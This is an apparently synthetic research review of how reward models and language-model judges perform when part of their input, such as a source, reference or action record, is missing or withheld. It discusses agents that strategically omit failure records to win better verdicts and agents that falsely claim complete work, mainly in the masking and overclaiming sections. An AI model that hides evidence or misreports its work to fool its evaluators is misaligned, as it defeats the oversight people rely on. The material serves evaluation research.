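# Reward Models and Judges When Part of Their Input Is Missing or Hidden

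## What evaluators read, and how parts of it go missing

A reward model gives a numerical score to another model's output, and developers usually train it on human preferences. A judge reads an output and gives a verdict, a score or a list of faults. In most current systems, it is an ordinary language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for. The word "evaluator" covers both, along with humans who do the same job. Developers rely on automatic evaluators because models now write far more than people could check. The quality of a verdict depends on both the evaluator and the information it receives, which is often only a fraction of what a correct verdict depends on.

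Developers use the scores for testing and for training. In testing, a score helps them compare two systems, decide whether an answer is fit to send, or pick the best of several answers to one question. In training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, then 31,000 to train the policy against it. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, since a policy optimized too strongly for a learned score can raise the score without getting better. An evaluator's mistake in testing makes one measurement wrong, but a mistake in training may also change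 how the policy behaves.

### What goes in

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To fit it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L(θ) = −log σ( r_θ(q, a⁺) − r_θ(q, a⁻) )

Here q is the prompt, a⁺ is the answer people preferred, and a⁻ is the one they rejected. The score is r_θ, where θ is the model's adjustable weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer a⁺. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Both depend only on the gap, so adding five to every score changes neither. A score of 3 therefore means little by itself, and no particular score stands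 for "cannot tell".

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right, so its training labels don't record reasoning errors in solutions that reach a correct answer.

Judges are more flexible than reward models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the set of n items to evaluate, C is everything else in the prompt, including instructions, criteria, worked examples and interaction history, and R is the result. A judge can give one item an absolute score or label, compare two items, or rank a longer list or select the best item from it. Below, "context" means only the material the output had to respect, such as the question, a source document, the instructions or a record of actions. The definition doesn't require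 C to include this material.

Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund on a broken kettle. The customer-service agent, a language model that can act through tools such as a payment system, replies that it has paid, but the payment tool returned an error. A judge could read the question (the customer's request) and the answer (the agent's reply). It could also read a source (the shop's refund policy), an already approved reference answer, a rubric listing the criteria, or the action record, which would hold every tool call and its result. The input might also include an image, such as the customer's photograph of the kettle.

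Most judges get a small part of this. The judge prompt of MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat assistants, has slots only for the user's question and two answers. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), general-purpose judges see the prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference, while checks on summaries and search-based answers also include the source. Standard templates have no place for the judged system's instructions or the tools it called.

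Judges built to evaluate agents can receive much more input. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge reads the agent's actions step by step, and its prompt requires a failing verdict whenever the agent falsely implies that it used a tool. A judge prompt in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers screenshots, actions, the agent's reasoning and lists of on-screen elements, and forbids the judge from assuming anything beyond them.

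### Masks, and four ways to lose a payment record

The full input is a list of parts, x = (x₁, …, x_d). A mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, where a one hides the corresponding part. The masked input, x[m], has "NA" in place of each hidden part. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) gives an example in which x = (1.1, 2.3, −3.1, 8, 5.27) and m = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), so x[m] = (1.1, NA, −3.1, 8, NA). In the kettle example, x = (request, reply, policy, record), and the mask (0, 0, 0, 1) hides only the record from the judge.

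Josse and colleagues distinguish a list that marks hidden entries as NA from one that omits them, because NA shows that something belonged there. A judge can likewise tell from an empty field headed "payment record" that a record belonged in the prompt, but if the prompt has no such field, the judge has no sign that a record existed.

The record may go missing by accident. For example, if a logging server crashes for an hour, the judge receives every conversation from that hour without its record, whether or not the refund went through.

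Part of the input can also be missing because whoever built the check never sends it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge that reads only a customer-support agent's final answer with one that also reads every thought, tool call and observation. Its list of faults includes the "unsupported claim", a reply asserting something that no observation supports, which is the fault in the kettle refund. Kumar and colleagues call a judge without the context "blind" and the same judge with the context "informed". Designers can also remove the agent's claims and keep the evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes one condition that removes the agent's closing message and another that removes all of the agent's prose, leaving the judge with only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results.

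The agent may also hide parts of the input. Suppose the agent submits a summary of its actions to the judge, and the summary mentions the policy lookup and the customer's order number but leaves out the payment error. Hiding parts of the input to get a better verdict is called strategic withholding.

Finally, the full record can be in the prompt and have no effect on the verdict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) produced this type of failure on purpose in *Judging Against the Reference*, using reference answers instead of payment records. They asked thirteen language-model judges to grade candidate answers against a reference, then swapped the reference for a different, incorrect answer. A judge that uses the reference should grade against the new one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% accuracy to 49.8% when the new reference was drawn at random from the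 same dataset. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Half of the test items should have been graded "correct" and half "incorrect", so 36.2% is worse than random guessing and roughly what one would expect from a judge that often grades from memory. Consistent with this explanation, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer to the question.

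The size of this failure seems to depend a great deal on the model. On the same test, GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, a Chinese open model, lost 13.8 points while the plain version lost 49.3. Lee and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of such judges, but that is hard to accept without qualification given their own figures.

### Missing by chance and missing because of content

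A server crash and an evasive agent can leave the judge with the same x[m], which contains a request, a reply, a policy and a blank. The best verdict may still depend on what caused the blank.

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. Data are missing completely at random when their absence does not depend on any of the values, missing at random when it depends only on visible values, and missing not at random when it depends on the hidden value itself. Josse and colleagues illustrate this with a table of ages and incomes in which some incomes are blank. The blanks are missing at random if older people are less inclined to reveal their income, since age is visible, but missing not at random if rich people are less inclined to reveal it.

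A judge can average over a part that is missing by chance. It considers each thing the record might have contained, weights it by how often such records occur in conversations that otherwise look the same, and combines the results. With v for the visible parts, h for the hidden part and y for the correct verdict:

P(y | v) = Σ_h P(y | v, h) · P(h | v)

In practice, the weights P(h | v) are estimated from conversations whose records survived. Applying them to conversations with blanks assumes that the two groups are alike once v is taken into account. This assumption holds after a server crash, but not when an agent hides its failures, because the conversations with blanks then contain a disproportionate share of the failures. In that case, the evaluator needs to estimate P(y | v, m), which treats the mask m as evidence.

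*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) calls these two targets "missingness-unconditional" and "missingness-conditional". They are the same when the mask adds no information about the outcome beyond what the visible parts provide. In the paper's example from emergency medicine, a doctor wants to know whether a patient has a serious brain injury, and one useful predictor is whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer is itself evidence of an injury.

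Some invented numbers show how much the reason a record is missing can matter. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the agent says it has paid a refund, and that the payment went through in 900 and failed in 100. In the first case, a faulty server loses one record in ten regardless of content. In the second, the agent leaves out 90 of the 100 records of failed payments and, for brevity, 45 of the 900 records of successful ones. The judge passes a reply when the payment is more likely than not to have gone through.

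| Conversations with a blank record | Faulty server | Evasive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through | 90 | 45 |
| Payment failed | 10 | 90 |
| Probability of payment, given the blank | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Best verdict | pass | fail |
| Errors if the judge passes them all | 10 | 90 |

A judge that scores blanks by the overall average will pass them in both columns, since 90% of all the payments went through. No better rule is available for the faulty server, but for the evasive agent this rule passes 90 of the 100 failed refunds.

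If the builder never shows the record to the judge, all 1,000 records are blank. Averaging is then statistically safe, because a blank carries no information about any particular conversation. But it gives a probability of 0.90 every time, so the judge passes every reply and catches none of the failures.

Content-dependent gaps can sometimes be handled by fitting a separate model for each pattern of blanks. In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, this stayed close to the best achievable error under all five mechanisms they tried. Standard multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, did so only under the two where data were missing at random. But the mechanism has to stay the same between training and use. Catoire and colleagues call a change in it "missingness shift". If a server fault caused the blanks instead, a judge that had learned from the evasive agent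 to fail every blank would fail 90 genuine refunds out of 100. An agent that can choose what to leave out can also cause a shift by changing its choice.

A language model may also average badly even where averaging is valid. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sequence model trained only on complete sequences has had no mask markers in its training data, and that its prediction is not guaranteed to match the proper average over the hidden value.

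### Two demands on a verdict

Removing the greeting from the kettle conversation should not change the judge's verdict. But if the payment record is missing, the judge should revise its verdict to fit whatever the gap implies, or withhold it and ask for the record.

Kumar and colleagues propose a standard of sufficiency, under which an evaluator is adequate for a task when its input lets it distinguish cases that deserve different verdicts. A part of the input is irrelevant by this standard if the remaining parts already determine the verdict. Much of a long source document seems to be irrelevant in this sense. In their experiments, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) that it achieved with the full source.

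The small remainder can change a judge's verdict. In one of their test items, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system replied that its retrieved passages did not allow an estimate, although one passage gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in all three runs. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the error. The judge could hardly have seen the error without the passages, but it is troubling that it cleared the reply instead of reserving judgment.

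Meeting both demands is hard because the judge cannot tell from a blank what is missing, and because the same part can be decisive in one conversation and irrelevant in another. If the agent had admitted that the refund failed, for example, the judge would not have needed the payment record to check whether the customer got the money. Either demand is easy to meet alone. A judge that returns the same verdict whatever is missing meets the first, and a judge that withholds its verdict whenever anything is missing meets the second. "Robustness" here means meeting both demands. People often use the word for the first alone, but a judge that passes every refund would then count as fully robust.

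Common output formats leave evaluators little room to report that they lack the information to judge. A reward model's scale has no value reserved for doubt. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the judge must return true or false plus a confidence between 0 and 1, so a judge that lacks the decisive part of its input can show this only through low confidence. The scoring code in *trajectory-judge* forces confidence into the range from 0.5 to 1. It would also have counted an unreadable response as a vote for "clean", although none of the 2,000 verdicts was unreadable.

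## What language-model judges miss when context is withheld

Measuring how a missing source affects a judge requires keeping the judge the same and changing only what it reads. Kumar and colleagues, all at the company Hosho, did this in October 2026 with seven public datasets. They ran each judge with the source (informed) and without it (blind), using the same prompt and items. The datasets cover answers based on retrieved passages, news summaries, translations, claims paired with documents, responses to detailed instructions, general question answering and arithmetic problems. Each has human labels or outputs that a program can check, so the team did not have to decide for itself what counted as an error.

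### The same judge with and without the source

The two cleanest comparisons used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. At list prices, Opus cost about 17 times as much as Gemini per input token and 10 times as much per output token.

In the first comparison, the judges read 300 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the errors in answers based on retrieved passages. Each judge had to quote the text it thought was wrong. The judges were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged errors that were real) with recall (the share of real errors that were flagged). The best judge without the passages, Opus, scored 0.217. A mid-tier judge with the passages scored 0.336, and the best judge with them scored 0.476.

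The second comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, where people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed, so chance is 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Switching to a much more expensive judge therefore changed the score without the document by at most 0.022, while adding the document raised the score by about 0.2.

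Blind judges erred mostly by flagging correct text. In RAGTruth answers that contained no errors, they flagged 73–80% of the text, against 25–57% for informed judges. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, the blind judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. When given the article, the same judge flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the faulty ones.

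The number of extra errors a judge finds when it has the source is harder to measure, because it depends on how the judge's complaints are matched to the marked errors. On a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, the informed judge found 514 and the blind judge 366 when a small language model did the matching. Under a stricter rule that gives credit for overlapping quotations, the blind judge scored slightly higher, 95% to 92%, because a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap with most of its errors. The F1 and balanced-accuracy results are better evidence because they don't depend on either matching method.

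Giving the judge the source did not always help. Across 49 types of error, the source raised recall by 0.21 on average where the evidence was entirely outside the output, but lowered it by 0.10 where the evidence was all in the output. On two sets of translations from English, the judge did 7 to 11 points worse when it was given the original text. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use such a long source.

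### Why a more capable judge cannot restore what is missing

In the house-extension question, the reply that no cost estimate was possible was wrong, because one of the passages gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot, possibly up to $400–$500. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had never mentioned cost, so a judge that sees only the question and the reply can't tell whether the reply is correct.

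A blind judge reads y in both cases, so it must treat them alike. Suppose it flags the reply with probability f. It then catches the faulty case with probability f and passes the sound case with probability 1 − f, which gives:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [ f + (1 − f) ] = ½

This is chance level for any f and any judge, however capable. A judge quicker to flag errors than the one tested would have caught this one, but it would also have wrongly flagged a system that really had found nothing in its passages.

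Information theory has a general form of this result, the data-processing inequality. If A is whether the output is acceptable, X is everything the judge reads and R is its report, and the judge knows nothing else about the case, then:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; X)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A judge can lose information from its input but cannot add to it.

The inequality allows some blind judges to perform better than others, because real datasets are not made up of matched pairs like w and w′. A faulty answer often reads differently from a sound one, and a better judge may pick up more of these clues. Kumar and colleagues accept that three similar blind scores show a plateau over a narrow range of judges and do not prove a ceiling. To get more out of the answer alone, they added a program that looks for contradictions between its sentences. This lowered false alarms,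 but recall fell from 0.648 to 0.299 because most of the marked errors contradicted the source rather than the rest of the answer.

A judge can also draw on background knowledge about public facts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed and replacing the evidence with passages written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 3.5 still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of these matched the fact-checkers. The 27-billion-parameter version decided 21 and matched on 17. These rates are well above guessing, but some of the substitute passages may have been relevant by chance, and the judges chose which claims to decide. Even if every match came from background knowledge, it produced correct definite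 verdicts for at most 9% of the claims.

Background knowledge can also mislead a judge. In a question-answering test by Kumar and colleagues, the blind judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. They attribute the increase to the question leading the judge to form its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the test does not establish the cause, but the judges that ignored a swapped reference in Lee and colleagues' experiment seem to have done something similar.

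Background knowledge is of little use to a judge for private facts, such as what three retrieved passages contain or whether a shop's payment tool returned an error. The judge then has only the agent's own account, which is often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It admitted this in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. Even if the agent also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where it had opened every file, more than half of such claims would be false. A judge that reads only the final message has no good way to tell which claims those are.

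### Which context helps and which harms

When the source is unavailable, a known good answer seems a reasonable substitute. FRANK has a human-written reference summary for every article, so Kumar and colleagues could compare the summary with the article.

| What the judge read besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
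| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference summary alone was no better than no context, and adding it to the article eliminated 82% of the precision gained from the article. The likely reason is that a news story has many acceptable summaries, so a judge that relies on the reference marks a faithful sentence as an error when it reports something the reference leaves out. The judge may have relied on the reference even when it had the article because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one.

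The reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer. On HaluEval, a question-answering set, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.645 with neither. Some of the gain from the reference is automatic, since a correct answer repeats it, but the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers.

Giving a judge the wrong document is worse than giving it none. Without passages, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. The right passages lowered this to 7.5, while passages from a different question raised it to 20.9. The wrong passages also raised recall from 0.607 to 0.761, but only because the judge flagged more text, which happened to include some real errors. A retrieval system that sometimes fetches the wrong page could therefore increase a judge's recall while making its flags less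 reliable.

An incomplete record can make judges miss errors they would catch without it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had to decide whether a cited document was still in force. With a correct record of which documents had replaced which, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted some entries. On the affected citations, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated documents than they did from the texts alone, usually without comment. They seem to have read a missing entry as a sign that nothing had changed. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete made three of the four judges rely on it less, and their performance returned most of the way to what it was without the record, false alarms included.

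In the Hosho experiments, showing judges only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, preserved nearly all of the recall. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the test missed the team's target. When judges saw only the other 89% of the source, false alarms nearly tripled. The team got a better result by keeping the whole source, numbering its sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint, which cut false alarms to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a point. Mixing the right source with as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. Judges apparently perform much better with the right document among irrelevant ones than with the wrong document alone.

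All these tests concern errors in an output's text, but judges also miss omissions, even when they are given the context.

### When a system revises on a blind judge's feedback

Developers often have the system that wrote an answer revise it using the judge's feedback. If the judge flags an error that isn't there, the measurement is wrong, and the system may also change something that was right.

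Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements, such as length, format or keywords, a program can check. Two small open models had written 1,080 responses covering 1,664 requirements. The blind judge saw only the response. The model that had written it then revised it in the light of the judge's report, and the program counted how many requirements the new version met. In a control condition, the model received no report and was told only to revise. The team repeated the test on question answering and arithmetic, with these results:

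| After one round of revision | Requirements met (IFEval) | Answers correct (HaluEval) | Solutions correct (GSM8K, arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Checking program's report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's feedback was worse than no feedback. The writing model had the original instruction in every condition, so revising without feedback still helped, repairing 98 requirements and breaking 56. With the blind judge's report, the model repaired 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the response. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% at the start to 73%, 71% and 68% after successive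 rounds.

This judge did not even see the user's request, and few deployed judges have so little information. The team therefore ran a realistic follow-up in which the judge saw the request but not the requirements, as if a developer had put them in a private system prompt. In the study's most worrying result, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points and ended almost 14 points below the control.

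The other two datasets gave different results. On question answering, the blind judge's report did about as much harm as a bare request to revise, and on arithmetic the bare request did far more harm. The team's explanation is that a model can reread an instruction and check its work against it, whereas a finished calculation offers nothing new to consult, so a request to revise just prompts the model to change a correct answer. The finding that a blind judge's report is worse than no feedback therefore applies to instruction following, not to blind judges in general.

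Giving the judge the context does not guarantee better scores. The informed Gemini judge slightly lowered the arithmetic score because most of its complaints were wrong. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the informed version raised all three scores, by 7, 16 and 6 points, while the blind version again lowered all three, though the arithmetic drop was within the range of chance. The result of such a loop depends on how many of the complaints are true. These tests changed only individual answers, but training a policy against a blind judge would change the policy itself.

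Before running the study's experiments, the team wrote down 83 testable predictions, of which it later tested 81. Only 32 met the numerical thresholds set for them, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from the team's theory failed, as did every attempt to use an information measure to make predictions about individual items. The gap between blind and informed judges and the harm from blind feedback on IFEval both held up. The team kept its predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when it wrote them. It added the hidden-requirements test and the second judge afterwards, but ran each three times with similar results.

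### A third verdict for unresolved cases

One remedy is to let a judge return "unresolved" when it cannot check an answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes abstention as a third output for agents that settle bets on real events and must otherwise answer yes or no. Some of these agents correctly identified that they had only forecasts of the event and no report of its outcome, but still had to pick a side.

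*AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026), a paper from Alibaba Cloud, describes a three-valued verdict for tasks with several requirements. The verdict is "satisfied" if the evidence establishes that the agent met every requirement, "violated" if it establishes that the agent broke at least one, and "unresolved" otherwise. A proven violation therefore stands even if other evidence is missing. For example, proof that a refund went to the wrong customer is enough for a "violated" verdict, even without the log that shows the amount.

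Unresolved cases also affect the success rate. Let n₊, n₋ and n? be the numbers of satisfied, violated and unresolved cases, and N their total. If every unresolved case was really a failure, the success rate is n₊/N. If every one was a success, it is (n₊ + n?)/N. The true rate must lie between the two:

n₊/N ≤ true success rate ≤ (n₊ + n?)/N

In the invented refund example, 900 of 1,000 payments went through, and the evasive agent left out the records of 90 failed payments and 45 successful ones. The judge can confirm 855 successes and 10 failures, which leaves 135 cases unresolved. The lower bound on the success rate is 85.5% (855/1,000) and the upper bound is 99% (990/1,000), with the true rate of 90% between them. A developer who drops the unresolved cases gets 98.8% (855/865), well above the true rate. With the faulty server, which loses one record in ten regardless of content, dropping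 the unresolved cases gives exactly 90% (810/900). Bounds calculated this way are valid in both situations, so the developer does not need to know why the records are missing.

Gao tested the idea on 192 finished runs in which agents handled customers' returns in a simulated shop. A full check showed that 187 were correct. Gao then copied every run and removed the fields needed for the check. An ordinary checking program marked all 192 copies as failures, which would have cut the success rate from 97% to zero. A version that first tested whether the evidence was complete returned "unresolved" for all 192. In a second test, Gao withheld evidence from only 96 of the runs. That left 92 confirmed successes and put the success rate between 47.9% (92/192) and 97.9% (188/192).

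These bounds are correct but very wide. The gap between them is always n?/N, so losing half of the evidence leaves 50 points of uncertainty, too much to compare two decent agents. The bounds also assume that every definite verdict is right and that every unresolved case has a true answer. In another of Gao's experiments, some agents asked the customer a question and never got a reply. Without the reply, the right action was undefined, so bounds on the true success rate make no sense for those cases.

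Gao's checkers were programs that followed fixed rules, but a language model may have the third option and still not use it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges claims with evidence on both sides, along with a prompt that explained the verdict "conflicting" in detail and demonstrated it three times. The judges still returned "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of these claims. They returned one of those two verdicts at a comparable rate for claims where the right verdict was that the evidence was insufficient.

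Other judges answer "not enough information" too often. In the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the larger Qwen judge gave that answer for 151 of 300 claims even with the fact-checkers' evidence in its prompt, while the fact-checkers had given it for only 45. One claim named two men jailed for eight months after throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the incident and the sentence but didn't name the men, so the larger judge answered "not enough information", while the smaller one accepted the claim. Overall, the smaller judge was right on 186 claims and the larger on 156. The larger judge also decided less often than the smaller one when the evidence was removed. The researchers conclude that the models differed in how readily they decided, but that neither was better at distinguishing when evidence was present from when it was missing. However, the prompt asked for evidence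 of the whole claim, and the team had developed it on the smaller model, so the larger judge may have decided less often partly because it was following that instruction.

Not every "unresolved" verdict comes from the judge. In the system that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines, a validation rule produced 18 of the 33 remaining "not enough information" verdicts by overriding a definite answer. Testing whether a judge recognises missing evidence therefore requires saving its verdict before such rules apply.

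### Judges that look for the missing evidence

Sometimes the judge could look up the missing information. In the kettle case, it could query the payment system to see whether the $40 had left the account. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary judging, where the verdict depends only on the item and the context supplied. An evidence-seeking judge chooses a check, such as opening a file or running code, adds the result to its context, and then either makes another check or gives its verdict. This gets around the data-processing limit by enlarging the input.

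The advantage does not show up consistently on standard tests. When You et al. compared published and reproduced scores for judges of this broad type, the best one beat ordinary reasoning models on RM-Bench, 83.7% to 73.9%. On JudgeBench, it scored 66.7%, against 67.7% for the best ordinary model. Both benchmarks present fixed pairs of answers, which often leave a judge little evidence to find, so they are a poor measure of the benefits of seeking evidence.

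A more relevant test comes from Truth Audit Labs, an Indian AI assurance group. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, November 2026) examines agents that had done harm on a computer, for example by stealing files or card details. One judge read the record of the agent's actions and its final message. Another, running on the same model, could not see the record but had read-only tools to inspect the files, accounts and websites the agent had left behind.

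The two judges often missed different things. In two purpose-built environments, the record-reading judge caught 35 of 66 confirmed harms, or 53%. When a flag from either judge counted, the total rose to 62, or 94%. In one kind of case, the agent sent stolen data to an unusual place, which looked harmless in the record but was obvious in the files. On OS-Harm, an independent, human-labeled set, the gain was smaller, from 41 to 47 of 61 harms.

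On OS-Harm, the second judge found six more harms than the first, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 15 among 86 harmless cases. It also returned no verdict on 26 of 75 browser cases. The 94% excludes cases in which either judge abstained, so the coverage a user would get is lower. Inspecting the environment cost about 3.6 cents per case with a cheap model, around 1.7 times as much as a third judge that had both the tools and the record.

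The third judge, which had both the record and the tools, did less well than the two separate judges combined. On OS-Harm it caught 69% of harms, against their 77%, though in the purpose-built environments the difference was only one or two cases. The clearer finding is that it investigated less, averaging 7.4 checks per case, compared with 18.5 for the judge that had only the tools. Having the record apparently led the judge to check less, even though the agent under investigation had written part of that record. Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the two judges separate and sending cases for review when they disagree.

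Even a judge with tools cannot get some evidence. In one case, the judge inspected the computer before a keylogger had recorded anything. In another, the agent had deleted some documents, but the judge had no earlier copy of the folder, so it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

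## Reward models that barely use part of their input

The blind judges in those experiments never received the source. A reward model normally receives the question along with the answer, but its score does not show whether the question affected it. One simple check, the removal test, is to score the full input, delete one part, and score what is left. If the first score is r and the second is r*, the size of the change is |r − r*|.

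### When a small change is a fault

The change is hard to interpret without knowing how large it should have been. Suppose a reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Without the question, its best estimate is an average over the questions the answer might belong to, just as a judge missing a payment record that was lost by chance averages over what the record might have shown.

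Suppose a reward model scores answers to the question "What is 17 × 6?" Deleting the question should barely change the score of "17 × 6 = 102", because that answer restates the question. A bare "102" could answer many questions, so if 60% of such bare answers are correct, its score should fall from 1 to 0.6 when the question is deleted. If the score stays near 1, it may never have depended on the question, in which case the model would also accept "102" as the answer to 17 × 7.

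The size of the score change has a further flaw for reward models trained on preferences. Their loss depends only on gaps between scores for the same question, so it does not constrain an amount c(q) added to every score for question q. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that this shift alters the effect of swapping question q for q′ by c(q) − c(q′), and that it also alters the effect of deleting q. The change can therefore be large even when the same answer still scores highest. It is safer to check the ranking of the answers as well.

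### Mathematics solutions without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran the removal test on four open reward models that score solutions to math problems. They deleted the question, the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or all the steps, leaving only the final answer. In other conditions, they shuffled the questions so that each solution appeared under the wrong one, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

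They looked most closely at the smallest model, with 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question generally changed its scores least, and deleting all the steps changed them most. Deleting only the question also kept the ranking of the solutions closest to the original.

The team then had each reward model pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets of problems. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the Llama models chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker model.

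| What the reward model read | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
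| Solution under the wrong question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question reduced the gains from selection with the Skywork models by only 0.4 and 0.2 points, but those gains were just 2 or 3 points. The Llama models had larger gains. Without the question, the outcome model lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain, the same amount it lost without the first half of the steps. The finding that the question matters less than the reasoning therefore fits the Skywork models well but the Llama outcome model badly.

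Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and do not verify that it solves the problem. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem. The question may therefore add little information, as it would for "17 × 6 = 102".

The results with the wrong question suggest that the models do use the question. Almost every solution is wrong for a shuffled question, so a perfect verifier would give them all low scores and in effect choose at random. The Llama models came close to this, with 24.0% and 23.2% against 24.8% for no selection. A model that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions as it did with the right one. Putting random numbers in the question also makes correct solutions wrong, and this changed the scores most, especially on the school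 problems of GSM8K. The changes are reported as absolute values, so they don't show whether the scores fell, as they should have, but the question clearly had an effect.

The study does show that these models can choose fairly well from the solution alone. This is a risk when the reasoning in a solution is flawless but the problem was misread, and the study's deletions did not isolate such cases.

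### Swapping the question instead of deleting it

Swapping in a wrong question is often more revealing than deleting the question, because a wrong question contradicts the answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, at the Warsaw University of Technology, used swaps in October 2026 to test general-purpose reward models. They scored human-rated chat answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset, each under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random.

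Pairing an answer with the wrong prompt lowered its score by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations across seven reward models. Answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four others in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Prompts that asked for something related but different lowered scores by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations. Rewording the original prompt accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores.

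These models evidently use the prompt enough to detect whether an answer belongs to it. Random swaps do not test whether they also use it to distinguish correct from wrong answers on the same topic. The sensitivity is also fragile. Deleting the end-of-text marker, which carries no content, shrank the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use the marker.

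In another condition, they replaced every prompt with a single fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer, an earlier set of ratings, the models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, but only at −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The prompt therefore matters a great deal for comparing scores across questions, for example to filter training data.

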